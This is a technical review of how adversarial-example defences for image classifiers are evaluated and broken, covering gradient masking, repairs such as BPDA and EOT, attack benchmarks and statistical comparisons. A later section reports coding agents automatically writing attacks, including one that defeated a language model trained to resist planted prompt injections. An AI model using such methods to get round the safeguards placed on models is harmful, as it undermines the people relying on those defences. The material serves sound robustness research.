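
*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways the design of a defence can ruin its gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the model has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code stays the same while the value is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though a large enough change to the pixel alters the network's input. Gradients can also shatter when the loss saturates numerically.

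Defences that draw new random numbers for each prediction have stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from one draw applies to a version of the network that the next prediction won't use.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next round. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so if each of 100 rounds shrinks the gradient by a fifth, about two ten-billionths of it is left.

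Training alone can also mask gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained against a weak attack such as FGSM may learn gradients that point in useless directions near each image. FGSM then fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

### Two surveys of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead gradient-based attacks. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

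After that, researchers began to test defences with adaptive attacks, designed or tuned for the particular model and defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers using such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated every one, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Many papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

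| Defence | Survey | Reported robust accuracy | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compression and image repair | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image toward more probable ones | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

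The 2018 survey covers every defence of its kind at one conference, so its figure of seven out of nine is a fair estimate for that year. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their figure of 13 out of 13 doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. But their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences, so the defenders could have found the same weaknesses.

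### Tests for a broken attack

Each test below compares two results whose order is known in advance. Suppose an attack leaves 60% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 63% at ε = 8/255. Every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 60%, and the attack has missed adversarial examples on at least 3% of the images. These tests combine the advice of Carlini and colleagues with the warning signs from the 2018 survey.

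1. Remove the limit on the size of the change. The attack can now turn the image into any other image, including one from another class, so it must succeed on 100% of images. If it doesn't, the search is getting stuck or the code is wrong. There are also upper limits at finite budgets. For handwritten digits, the median ℓ2 distance to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so no classifier can have a median distance above that.
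2. Raise ε in steps. Success must never fall, and a large increase in ε should raise it a lot. This test is informative only for fixed-budget attacks. A smallest-change attack gives a curve of sorted distances, which can't go the wrong way even if the attack is poor.
3. Compare the attack with a single step. Many small steps should do better than FGSM. If they do worse, the search is probably stuck near a local maximum. A plot of the loss at each step will show this, and a smaller step size may help.
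4. Compare it with attacks that don't use the model's gradients. The evaluator should try a score-based or label-only attack, a transfer attack, and plain random sampling, with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. There should be very few images on which these succeed and the gradient attack fails. If there are many, the gradients are probably masked.
5. Double the number of steps. If success rises noticeably, the first run was too short.
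6. Simplify the defence. If it uses random numbers, fix them at one value. If it adds a component to an ordinary network, remove that component. The attack should now succeed easily, and if it still fails, the fault lies elsewhere.

Applying the fourth test to the results in the thermometer encoding paper would have revealed that its white-box attack had failed. The defenders reported 80% accuracy under that attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

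A small difference found after many queries is weak evidence of gradient masking, though. On one digit network, for example, Square Attack with 50 restarts beat white-box attacks by 0.75 points. Some failed tests also have causes other than the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that trying a few thousand random changes to each image lowered a complicated digit classifier's accuracy below 50%, because the classifier used random numbers and mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. If each submission has an independent 5% chance of an error, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting one.

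### Repairing the attack

When a step in the model has no useful derivative, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation for the backward pass only. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass still runs the real defence, so the loss and the final label are exact. Many defences clean up the image with a step $g$ that changes it little, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then treat the derivative of $g$ as 1, and use

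$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)} .$$

For thermometer encoding, the attack replaced each one or zero, on the backward pass, with the amount by which the pixel value exceeds the threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six entries rise at the same rate as the pixel value, so the attacker can add up the network's derivatives with respect to those six to get a gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective, because it was then attacking a different model.

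This attack with ε = 0.031 reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding to 30%. A network with adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the random numbers, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y) .$$

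One defence enlarged each ImageNet picture from 299 pixels wide to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at random within padding that brought it to 331, giving 12,528 combinations. Its developers had attacked a small fixed set of these and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". But the attacker doesn't need to cover them all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew new combinations at each step and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an image as misclassified only if the model got it wrong in all ten trials.

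If a defence runs a long loop to clean up the image, the attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images it should leave unchanged, though in practice it may still alter them. Defense-GAN, the one defence in the 2018 survey that was only partly broken, uses an image generator to rebuild each picture. Adversarial examples made by the generator would have defeated the defence if it had rebuilt them exactly, but it didn't do so reliably. The attackers switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images.

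Another repair is to change the loss. Tramèr and colleagues advise choosing a loss that is consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect search can end at an image that doesn't fool the defence. One of their 13 defences, for example, adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits then shift too much in favour of another class. PGD's images fail this check because the network is abnormally confident in them, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

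$$\left\| z(x') - z(x_t) \right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits, so that the altered image would look like an ordinary one to the detector. The defence's paper had reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. It detected 17% of these, and none after the attack also averaged this loss over the noise. The attack fooled the classifier every time.

When a defence combines a classifier with a detector, an attack has to defeat both at once. Evaluators sometimes leave out the part that is hard to attack. One team protected a network by first compressing each image in JPEG format. Because they couldn't differentiate through the compression, they attacked the network without it, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. They used DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, where compression can easily undo the error. For complicated defences, Tramèr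 and colleagues suggest finding the one or two parts that matter most and designing the attack's loss function to target those, but the final test must still run the whole defence.

### From 50% to 0.16%

The k-winners-take-all defence, on which Square Attack outdid the other parts of AutoAttack, is an example of how diagnosing a failed attack and repairing it work together. The network keeps only the strongest tenth of the activations in each layer, so a slight change to the image alters which ones it keeps, and the output jumps. The developers intended this to make gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, for perturbations of up to 8/255, they reported 50.0% robust accuracy with adversarial training and 13.1% without it.

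Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in the original evaluation before they ran anything. The gradient attacks had taken only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. The evaluation didn't include a plot of accuracy against ε. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack minimise the ℓ2 size of a change, so they should have done much worse than attacks designed for ℓ∞, but the two kinds of attack often scored within a few points of each other. The only black-box test was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network. Such attacks are often weak because two copies can differ a great deal internally.

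The first test ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The second test plotted the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score at points along a random direction from an image. The margin stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a 0.1% change to the image. The gradient was correct on each small plateau but carried no information about the jumps.

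To see the slope across many plateaus, they averaged the gradient over random points around the current image:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[ \nabla_x L(x+\delta_j, y) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j, y) \right],$$

with $M$ = 20,000 and each $\delta_j$ drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. After 100 steps with this gradient, accuracy was 0.16% on the network with adversarial training and 0% on the other.

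The attack needed two million gradients per image, far more than a standard suite uses. Even with extra restarts of Square Attack, AutoAttack had left a network of this kind with 7.40% accuracy. Adversarial training alone would have given a far more robust network. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several combined defences. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

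### Six automatic indicators

That diagnosis took expert judgement. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned parts of it into automatic checks, each paired with a fix for the failure it detects.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation gives an error | A differentiable stand-in |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Averaging gradients |
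| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a point that isn't one | Returning the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified model under attack but not the full defence | Attacking all components |
| Unconstrained failure | An attack with no limit on ε fails | Another loss |

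For the second indicator, the evaluator draws 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image. The average of $|L_0 - L_i| / L_0$ must stay below 10%, where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ is the loss at the $i$-th point.

To save computation, the evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the attack, since either fault would make a full run pointless. The evaluator then checks the next three, and runs the unlimited attack only if the attack still fails and none of these checks explains why.

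Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, most of which earlier work had already broken, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original evaluation, under Auto-PGD with two losses, and after the repairs:

| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
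| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on sensitivity to noise | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Detector with a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The ensemble scored high because PGD was run for only 10 steps, and running it for 100 brought the score to zero. On the random transformations, the original attack had found adversarial examples for 33% of the images but discarded them because the code returned the last point. The table also shows why one loss isn't enough. DLR works better on distillation but much worse on the two detectors. On the detector with a rejection class, all the logits can become nearly equal, which brings DLR's denominator close to zero.

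None of the indicators detected an attack failure on an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy or on an adversarially trained one with 48%. On the k-winners-take-all network, two indicators still detected a failure after the repairs to the attack, and the measured robust accuracy of 9% was indeed too high.

The last indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six further defended networks. The unlimited attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images for every network, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255. One of the six networks was trained with extra unlabelled images, and the rest of AutoAttack found almost no adversarial examples for it that Auto-PGD with DLR had missed, so the indicator was probably a false alarm for that network at 8/255.

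### What the tests miss

An attack can pass every test and still be weak. It may always stop at a local maximum of the loss when a slightly higher one nearby would change the label. In that case, more steps won't help, its success rate will still rise with ε, and black-box attacks may miss the same examples. AutoAttack, for example, gave no warning about the two MeanSparse networks. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item on it. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

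New kinds of failure continue to appear. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review by an independent researcher, collects several:

- TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.
- Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, lost their apparent robustness once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness often enough.
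- In some networks, one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and steers the attack in a poor direction. An attack that treats the terms separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Each case calls for an attack that suits the model, but nobody has found a standard way to specify one. The word "adaptive" also has two meanings. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, notes that machine learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. Some papers treat a fixed suite as an adequate substitute. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist, including its advice to use adaptive attacks, and presents AutoAttack as the answer, although AutoAttack isn't designed around any particular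 defence.

Adaptive results also depend on the evaluator's skill and patience. If one team spends a week attacking defence A and another a month attacking defence B, B may score lower only because its evaluators had more time. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The same problem arises with language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses adaptive attacks to bypass published defences.

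### AI agents that write attacks

AI agents may make that conclusion out of date. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break image defences on their own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46, yielding 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from an online course, rewritten to be short and clear. The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. An attack succeeds if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

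The agent works through four steps, and the number of defences that passed each step shows where it got stuck. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 research implementations in March 2025:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 11 |

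Much of the difficulty in breaking the defences was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Masked gradients caused the rest of the difficulty. In one case the agent made up a gradient for a step that had no derivative, using the sum of the input pixels. When the PGD attack failed because of misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

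In the version published in July 2025, the agents together broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the course versions. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Newer models would probably do better. A perfect score may be impossible, because some defences may really keep more than half of their accuracy. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept just over half of its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

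In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published attacks on language models, a score to improve and a fixed amount of computation, and let them write new attack algorithms. One target was a published model trained to resist instructions planted in its input. The best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, even though the agents had developed it on other models. The best earlier method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

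Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known techniques, and agents that started with only one earlier method did much worse. The agents were also given a loss to minimise, whereas for many image defences the hard part is finding a suitable one. So the result doesn't show that agents can handle every defence in the 2020 survey. But the agents did take known attacks and adjust them until they worked, which many defenders failed to do. *Claudini* proposes such an automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. In the March 2025 tests on images, the search cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The evaluator needn't trust the agent, because anyone can run the defended model on the altered images and measure how much the images were changed.

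## Comparing the strength of attacks on the same model

A new attack, whether a researcher or an AI agent designed it, usually comes with the claim that it beats older ones. The claim may hold only on one model or at one perturbation budget. The new attack may also have won only because the older ones had less computation or worse settings. To check the claim, researchers have to run the attacks under equal conditions, choose a measure of strength, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

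### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between two attacks is fair if:

- both attack the same model, on the same images and under the same norm;
- the same rule decides what counts as a success, including for images that the model mislabels before any attack;
- both may use the same total number of forward and backward passes per image;
- both had similar tuning, which can mean none, on images outside the test;
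- the evaluator keeps the best point that each attack found, even if the attack returns another.

Cinà and colleagues built the AttackBench benchmark to enforce these conditions without changing any attack's code. A wrapper around the model counts the passes for each image. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish its loop without crashing but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example found by then. The attacks run with their default settings, except that most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack need shorter runs to fit within the limit.

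AttackBench compares distances, so it runs each fixed-budget attack ten times at different perturbation budgets. Under ℓ∞, the first run uses ε = 1/255. If the attack fails there and at 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, the remaining six runs narrow down the range between 4/255 and 8/255. With a total limit of 2,000 passes, each run gets about 200 passes, or 100 steps. An attack that does well at 8/255 with all 2,000 passes may therefore rank lower in AttackBench than in a test at that single budget.

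Attacks that use the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. On ImageNet under ℓ1, Auto-PGD did slightly better than PDPGD but took three times as long. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) defines the attacker's budget as the size of the change plus the time taken, with time multiplied by a chosen weight. On handwritten digits, including time hardly affected the ranking of attacks under ℓ∞, but under ℓ0 even a small weight on time changed the ranking.

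### The attack frontier and attack optimality

Researchers can't measure how far an attack falls short of the true minimal distance, because they don't know that distance. They can measure how far it falls short of the best result from a pool of attacks $\mathcal{A}$. For each image, the attack frontier keeps the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found:

$$d_{\text{att}}(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x) .$$

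These distances give a robustness curve $\rho_{\text{att}}$, which reaches zero at some budget $\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$. Attack optimality compares the area under one attack's curve with the area under the frontier's:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\text{att}} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{att}}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\text{att}} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{att}}} \rho_{\text{att}}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon} ,$$

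where $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered images. The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$ is the area that would remain if an attack failed on every image at all budgets up to $\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier scores 1. (The Defense Optimality Index applies the same idea to models.)

Suppose a model labels four images correctly. Attack A fools it with changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and attack B with changes of 3, 3, 6 and 10. The frontier's distances are 2, 3, 6 and 8, so $\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$ is 8. The area under A's curve is the mean of its distances, which is 5. B's last distance lies beyond the limit and counts as 8, so the area under B's curve is also 5. The frontier's area is 4.75. Both attacks score (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.75) = 3/3.25, or about 0.92. Their robust accuracies nevertheless differ:

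| | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Attack B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Frontier | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Attack A is stronger at budgets of 2 and 8, and attack B is stronger at 3. Comparing their strength therefore requires a stated budget or a stated way of averaging over budgets. Attack optimality weights every budget up to $\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$ equally.

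The score leaves out anything beyond $\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$. B would score the same if it had needed a change of 100 on the fourth image or had failed on it, so Cinà and colleagues also report how often each attack succeeds with no limit on the change. One very robust image can also raise all the scores. If both attacks needed a change of 20 on the fourth image, both would score 0.98 instead of 0.92, although their results on the other three images would be unchanged. A score of 0.98 may therefore hide sizeable differences at the budgets that matter.

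Some earlier measures were cruder. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* first ranked attacks by the budget they needed to push a digit classifier's accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB ranked 136th and 137th of 192 ℓ2 attacks because their tiny changes to the input brought accuracy close to zero but never below 1%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, instead measured the gap between the robust accuracy under each attack and under the best attack in the pool, at five budgets on each of six models, and reported the average and largest gaps. The largest gap is still worth reporting because an average can hide a complete failure on one model.

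*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* then proposed ranking attacks by their distance from a frontier, defined at each budget as the lowest accuracy that any single attack leaves. AttackBench instead uses the best attack for each image. Suppose one attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 1 and 9 on two images, and another finds them at 9 and 1. At a budget of 1, each attack leaves 50% accuracy, so the single-attack frontier is at 50%, while using the best attack for each image gives 0%.

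### How the pool and the model affect the ranking

Adding an attack to the pool can change the order of the attacks already in it. If a third attack, C, finds distances of 9, 9, 3 and 3.5 on the same four images, the frontier becomes 2, 3, 3 and 3.5, and $\varepsilon_{\text{att}}$ falls from 8 to 3.5. A and B, which were tied before, now score 0.6 and 0.4, and C scores 0.2. The distances found by A and B haven't changed, but the index no longer covers budgets above 3.5.

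C ranks last, although it found by far the smallest changes on two images. An evaluator measuring the model's robustness should still keep C, because without it the estimates for those two images would be about twice as large. A ranking shows which attack to run if there is only time for one, but not which attacks work well together.

The model matters just as much. AttackBench's overall score is an average over several models, and these are some of the scores under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10:

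| Attack | Network trained for certified robustness | Network trained to be unsure about altered images | Average over five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| FMN | 84.5% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| PGD adapted to ℓ0 | 86.9% | 42.6% | 66.7% |

The ℓ0 version of PGD beats FMN on one network and trails it by about 40 points on another. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* found even larger shifts among 576 attacks, most of which combined parts of known attacks in new ways. Under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary digit classifier had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. No attack was the best at every budget. The rankings also changed a lot between norms, and the rankings on CIFAR-10 did not resemble those on any of the other six datasets.

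So a researcher who develops an attack on undefended networks has little reason to expect the same lead on defended ones.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 passes per image. The table gives the two highest average scores on CIFAR-10 and the leader on ImageNet:

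| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | Auto-PGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with target classes, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% | Auto-PGD with target classes |

Only σ-zero has a large lead. Under ℓ2, the top two attacks have the same score to one decimal place, and under ℓ∞, the top two are versions of the same attack. The older BIM attack, a 2016 version of PGD that starts at the original image, was close behind under ℓ∞ at 94.6%. No attack scored 100%, so even the leaders missed some smaller changes that another attack found.

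Different versions of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. In the ℓ1 test on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored about 91%, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts at each budget, which is five in the Toolbox and one in the original code. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets. Five starts is a reasonable default for a test at one ε with plenty of time, so the low score doesn't show that the Toolbox's code is wrong.

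The gaps were nearly as large on ImageNet, where the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio, but they don't report testing both with the same loss. The loss is unlikely to explain the gaps fully, because when Croce and Hein switched Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the difference-of-logits ratio, average robust accuracy on 43 models fell by only 5.5 points.

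Other faults made one library's DeepFool crash on certain class labels and another library's FMN crash under ℓ0. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough, so these versions get fewer steps when passes are limited. A researcher who reports beating an older attack should therefore name the implementation used, and try a second one if the older attack performs surprisingly poorly.

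### Paired tests on the same images

When two attacks run on the same images, most images say nothing about which attack is stronger, because both attacks succeed or both fail. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, uses McNemar's test for such cases. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first attack fools and $c$ the number that only the second fools. If the attacks are equally strong, each of these $b + c$ images is as likely to be in one group as in the other, like the outcome of a coin toss. The usual test statistic is

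$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the attacks were equally strong.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the attack SDM, reported that PGD fooled an adversarially trained network on 56.55% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on 56.28%. PGD alone succeeded on 184 images and the Carlini-Wagner attack alone on 157. The statistic is 26²/341, or about 1.98, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference is 0.27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of images would widen the interval to ±1.37 points.

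McNemar's test looks at one budget. To compare whole curves, researchers can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, keeping the two attacks' distances for each image together.
2. Compute the difference between the areas under the two curves.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

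The upper limit of the area should stay the same for every random draw, because it depends on the single most robust image and about 37% of the draws leave that image out.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can also compare distances. It ranks the differences between the two attacks by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in the same direction. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) uses paired tests only for measures taken on the same adversarial examples. Two attacks usually succeed on different images, so comparing only each attack's successful examples doesn't give paired data. This comparison can also make the weaker attack look stronger if that attack succeeds only on the easy images.

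Comparing many pairs of attacks produces false positives. AttackBench's 42 ℓ2 implementations form 861 pairs, and if all of them were equally strong, about 43 pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* ran 1,690 tests and therefore divided its threshold of 1% by 1,690. About nine in ten results were still significant, but some of the differences were small. For example, cross-entropy was significantly better than Carlini and Wagner's loss under one condition, although it won only 61% of the paired comparisons. A paper should therefore report the size of a difference along with the p-value.

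The results of these tests apply only to the network tested. Using more images makes the result for that network more precise, but a claim about adversarially trained networks in general requires testing many networks and counting each as one observation.

### Random seeds

An attack's results also vary with its starting points and random choices. This variation was negligible for AutoAttack, but other attacks vary more. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with ten seeds on 1,000 images against an adversarially trained digit classifier. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.1 points under ℓ∞ and 1.4 points under ℓ2. The difference between two runs of the same ℓ2 attack would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2 points. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a standard deviation across three seeds of up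 to 1.2 points on individual models, but at most 0.3 points for the average over eleven models.

Researchers should therefore run each attack with several seeds and report the average and spread of the results. They can also keep each image's best result across seeds, but then those runs are restarts, and their passes count toward the attack's limit.

### Attack ensembles with a query limit

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes and scores each one separately. An evaluator measuring a model wants to know how to divide a limited number of queries among several attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They ran each attack in their pool for 1,000 queries on 17 defended models and recorded the best distance after every 10 queries. They did the same for restarts and for runs aimed at particular classes. These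 records let them calculate how any combination would have performed without running the attacks again.

Their greedy algorithm builds an ensemble as follows:

1. It starts with no queries for any attack.
2. It considers every permitted increase, such as giving an unused attack 100 queries or raising another from 300 to 500.
3. For each increase, it computes the gain in average attack optimality over the 17 models and divides it by the number of added queries.
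4. It makes the increase with the highest gain per query, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queries run out or nothing helps.

Suppose the average optimality is 90.0%. Raising one attack from 300 to 500 queries would bring it to 90.6%, a gain of 0.003 points per query. Starting a new attack with 100 queries would bring it to only 90.4%, but the gain per query is larger, at 0.004 points, so the algorithm starts the new attack. This method uses queries efficiently but doesn't guarantee the best combination.

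The algorithm never removes queries it has assigned to an attack, so the ensemble for 4,000 queries per image is part of the one for 8,000, which is part of the one for 12,000. Under ℓ∞, for example, the two smaller ensembles contain only FMN and APGD_min (a version of Auto-PGD that searches for the smallest change), and the largest adds PDPGD. An evaluator can start with the smallest ensemble and continue from there if the result is unclear.

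### The ensembles against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other defended models, where average optimality was within 0.4 points of the figure for the 17 models used to build them. The table shows how many of the 13 models the ensembles attacked at least as well as AutoAttack did, and how the average robust accuracy at the reference budget differed:

| Comparison with AutoAttack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
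|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve, 4,000 queries | 8 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Whole curve, 12,000 queries | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Reference budget, 12,000 queries | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average robust accuracy at that budget | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles are clearly better under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3%, while the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. Even the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the reference budget on all 13 models, and it used fewer queries on most of the CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack is better under ℓ∞ at the reference budget, the setting used in the best-known ranking. Its average lead is only two images in 1,000, but on one ImageNet model it reduced accuracy to 32.2%, compared with 33.1% for the largest ensemble.

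Comparing whole curves gives the ensembles an advantage. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles to do well on whole curves, whereas AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. Under ℓ∞, ten wins in 13 is also not overwhelming evidence. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each model, one or the other would win at least ten times in about 9% of such tests.

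At the reference budgets, AutoAttack used fewer queries than the largest ensemble on all 13 models, between 192 and 7,006 per image. It needs few queries on weak models because it skips images once it has fooled the model on them. On the ImageNet model where it left 32.2% robust accuracy, it used 3,244 per image. But the ensemble's queries produce a whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. AutoAttack is still the better choice for measuring robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, while the ensembles are better for a curve or any ℓ2 test.

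The ensembles can also save work when an evaluator only wants to know whether a new model beats an established one. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞. The established network kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 after 12,000 queries per image. The candidate, trained against three norms at once, kept 36.0% after 4,000, and its curve was lower throughout. Further queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so it would lose the full test too, and the evaluator can skip the remaining 8,000 queries per image.

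Accepting a candidate early would be unsafe, because one that leads after 4,000 queries may fall behind after 12,000. Even the rejection applies only to this set of attacks, although a new attack is unlikely to reverse a 30-point gap.

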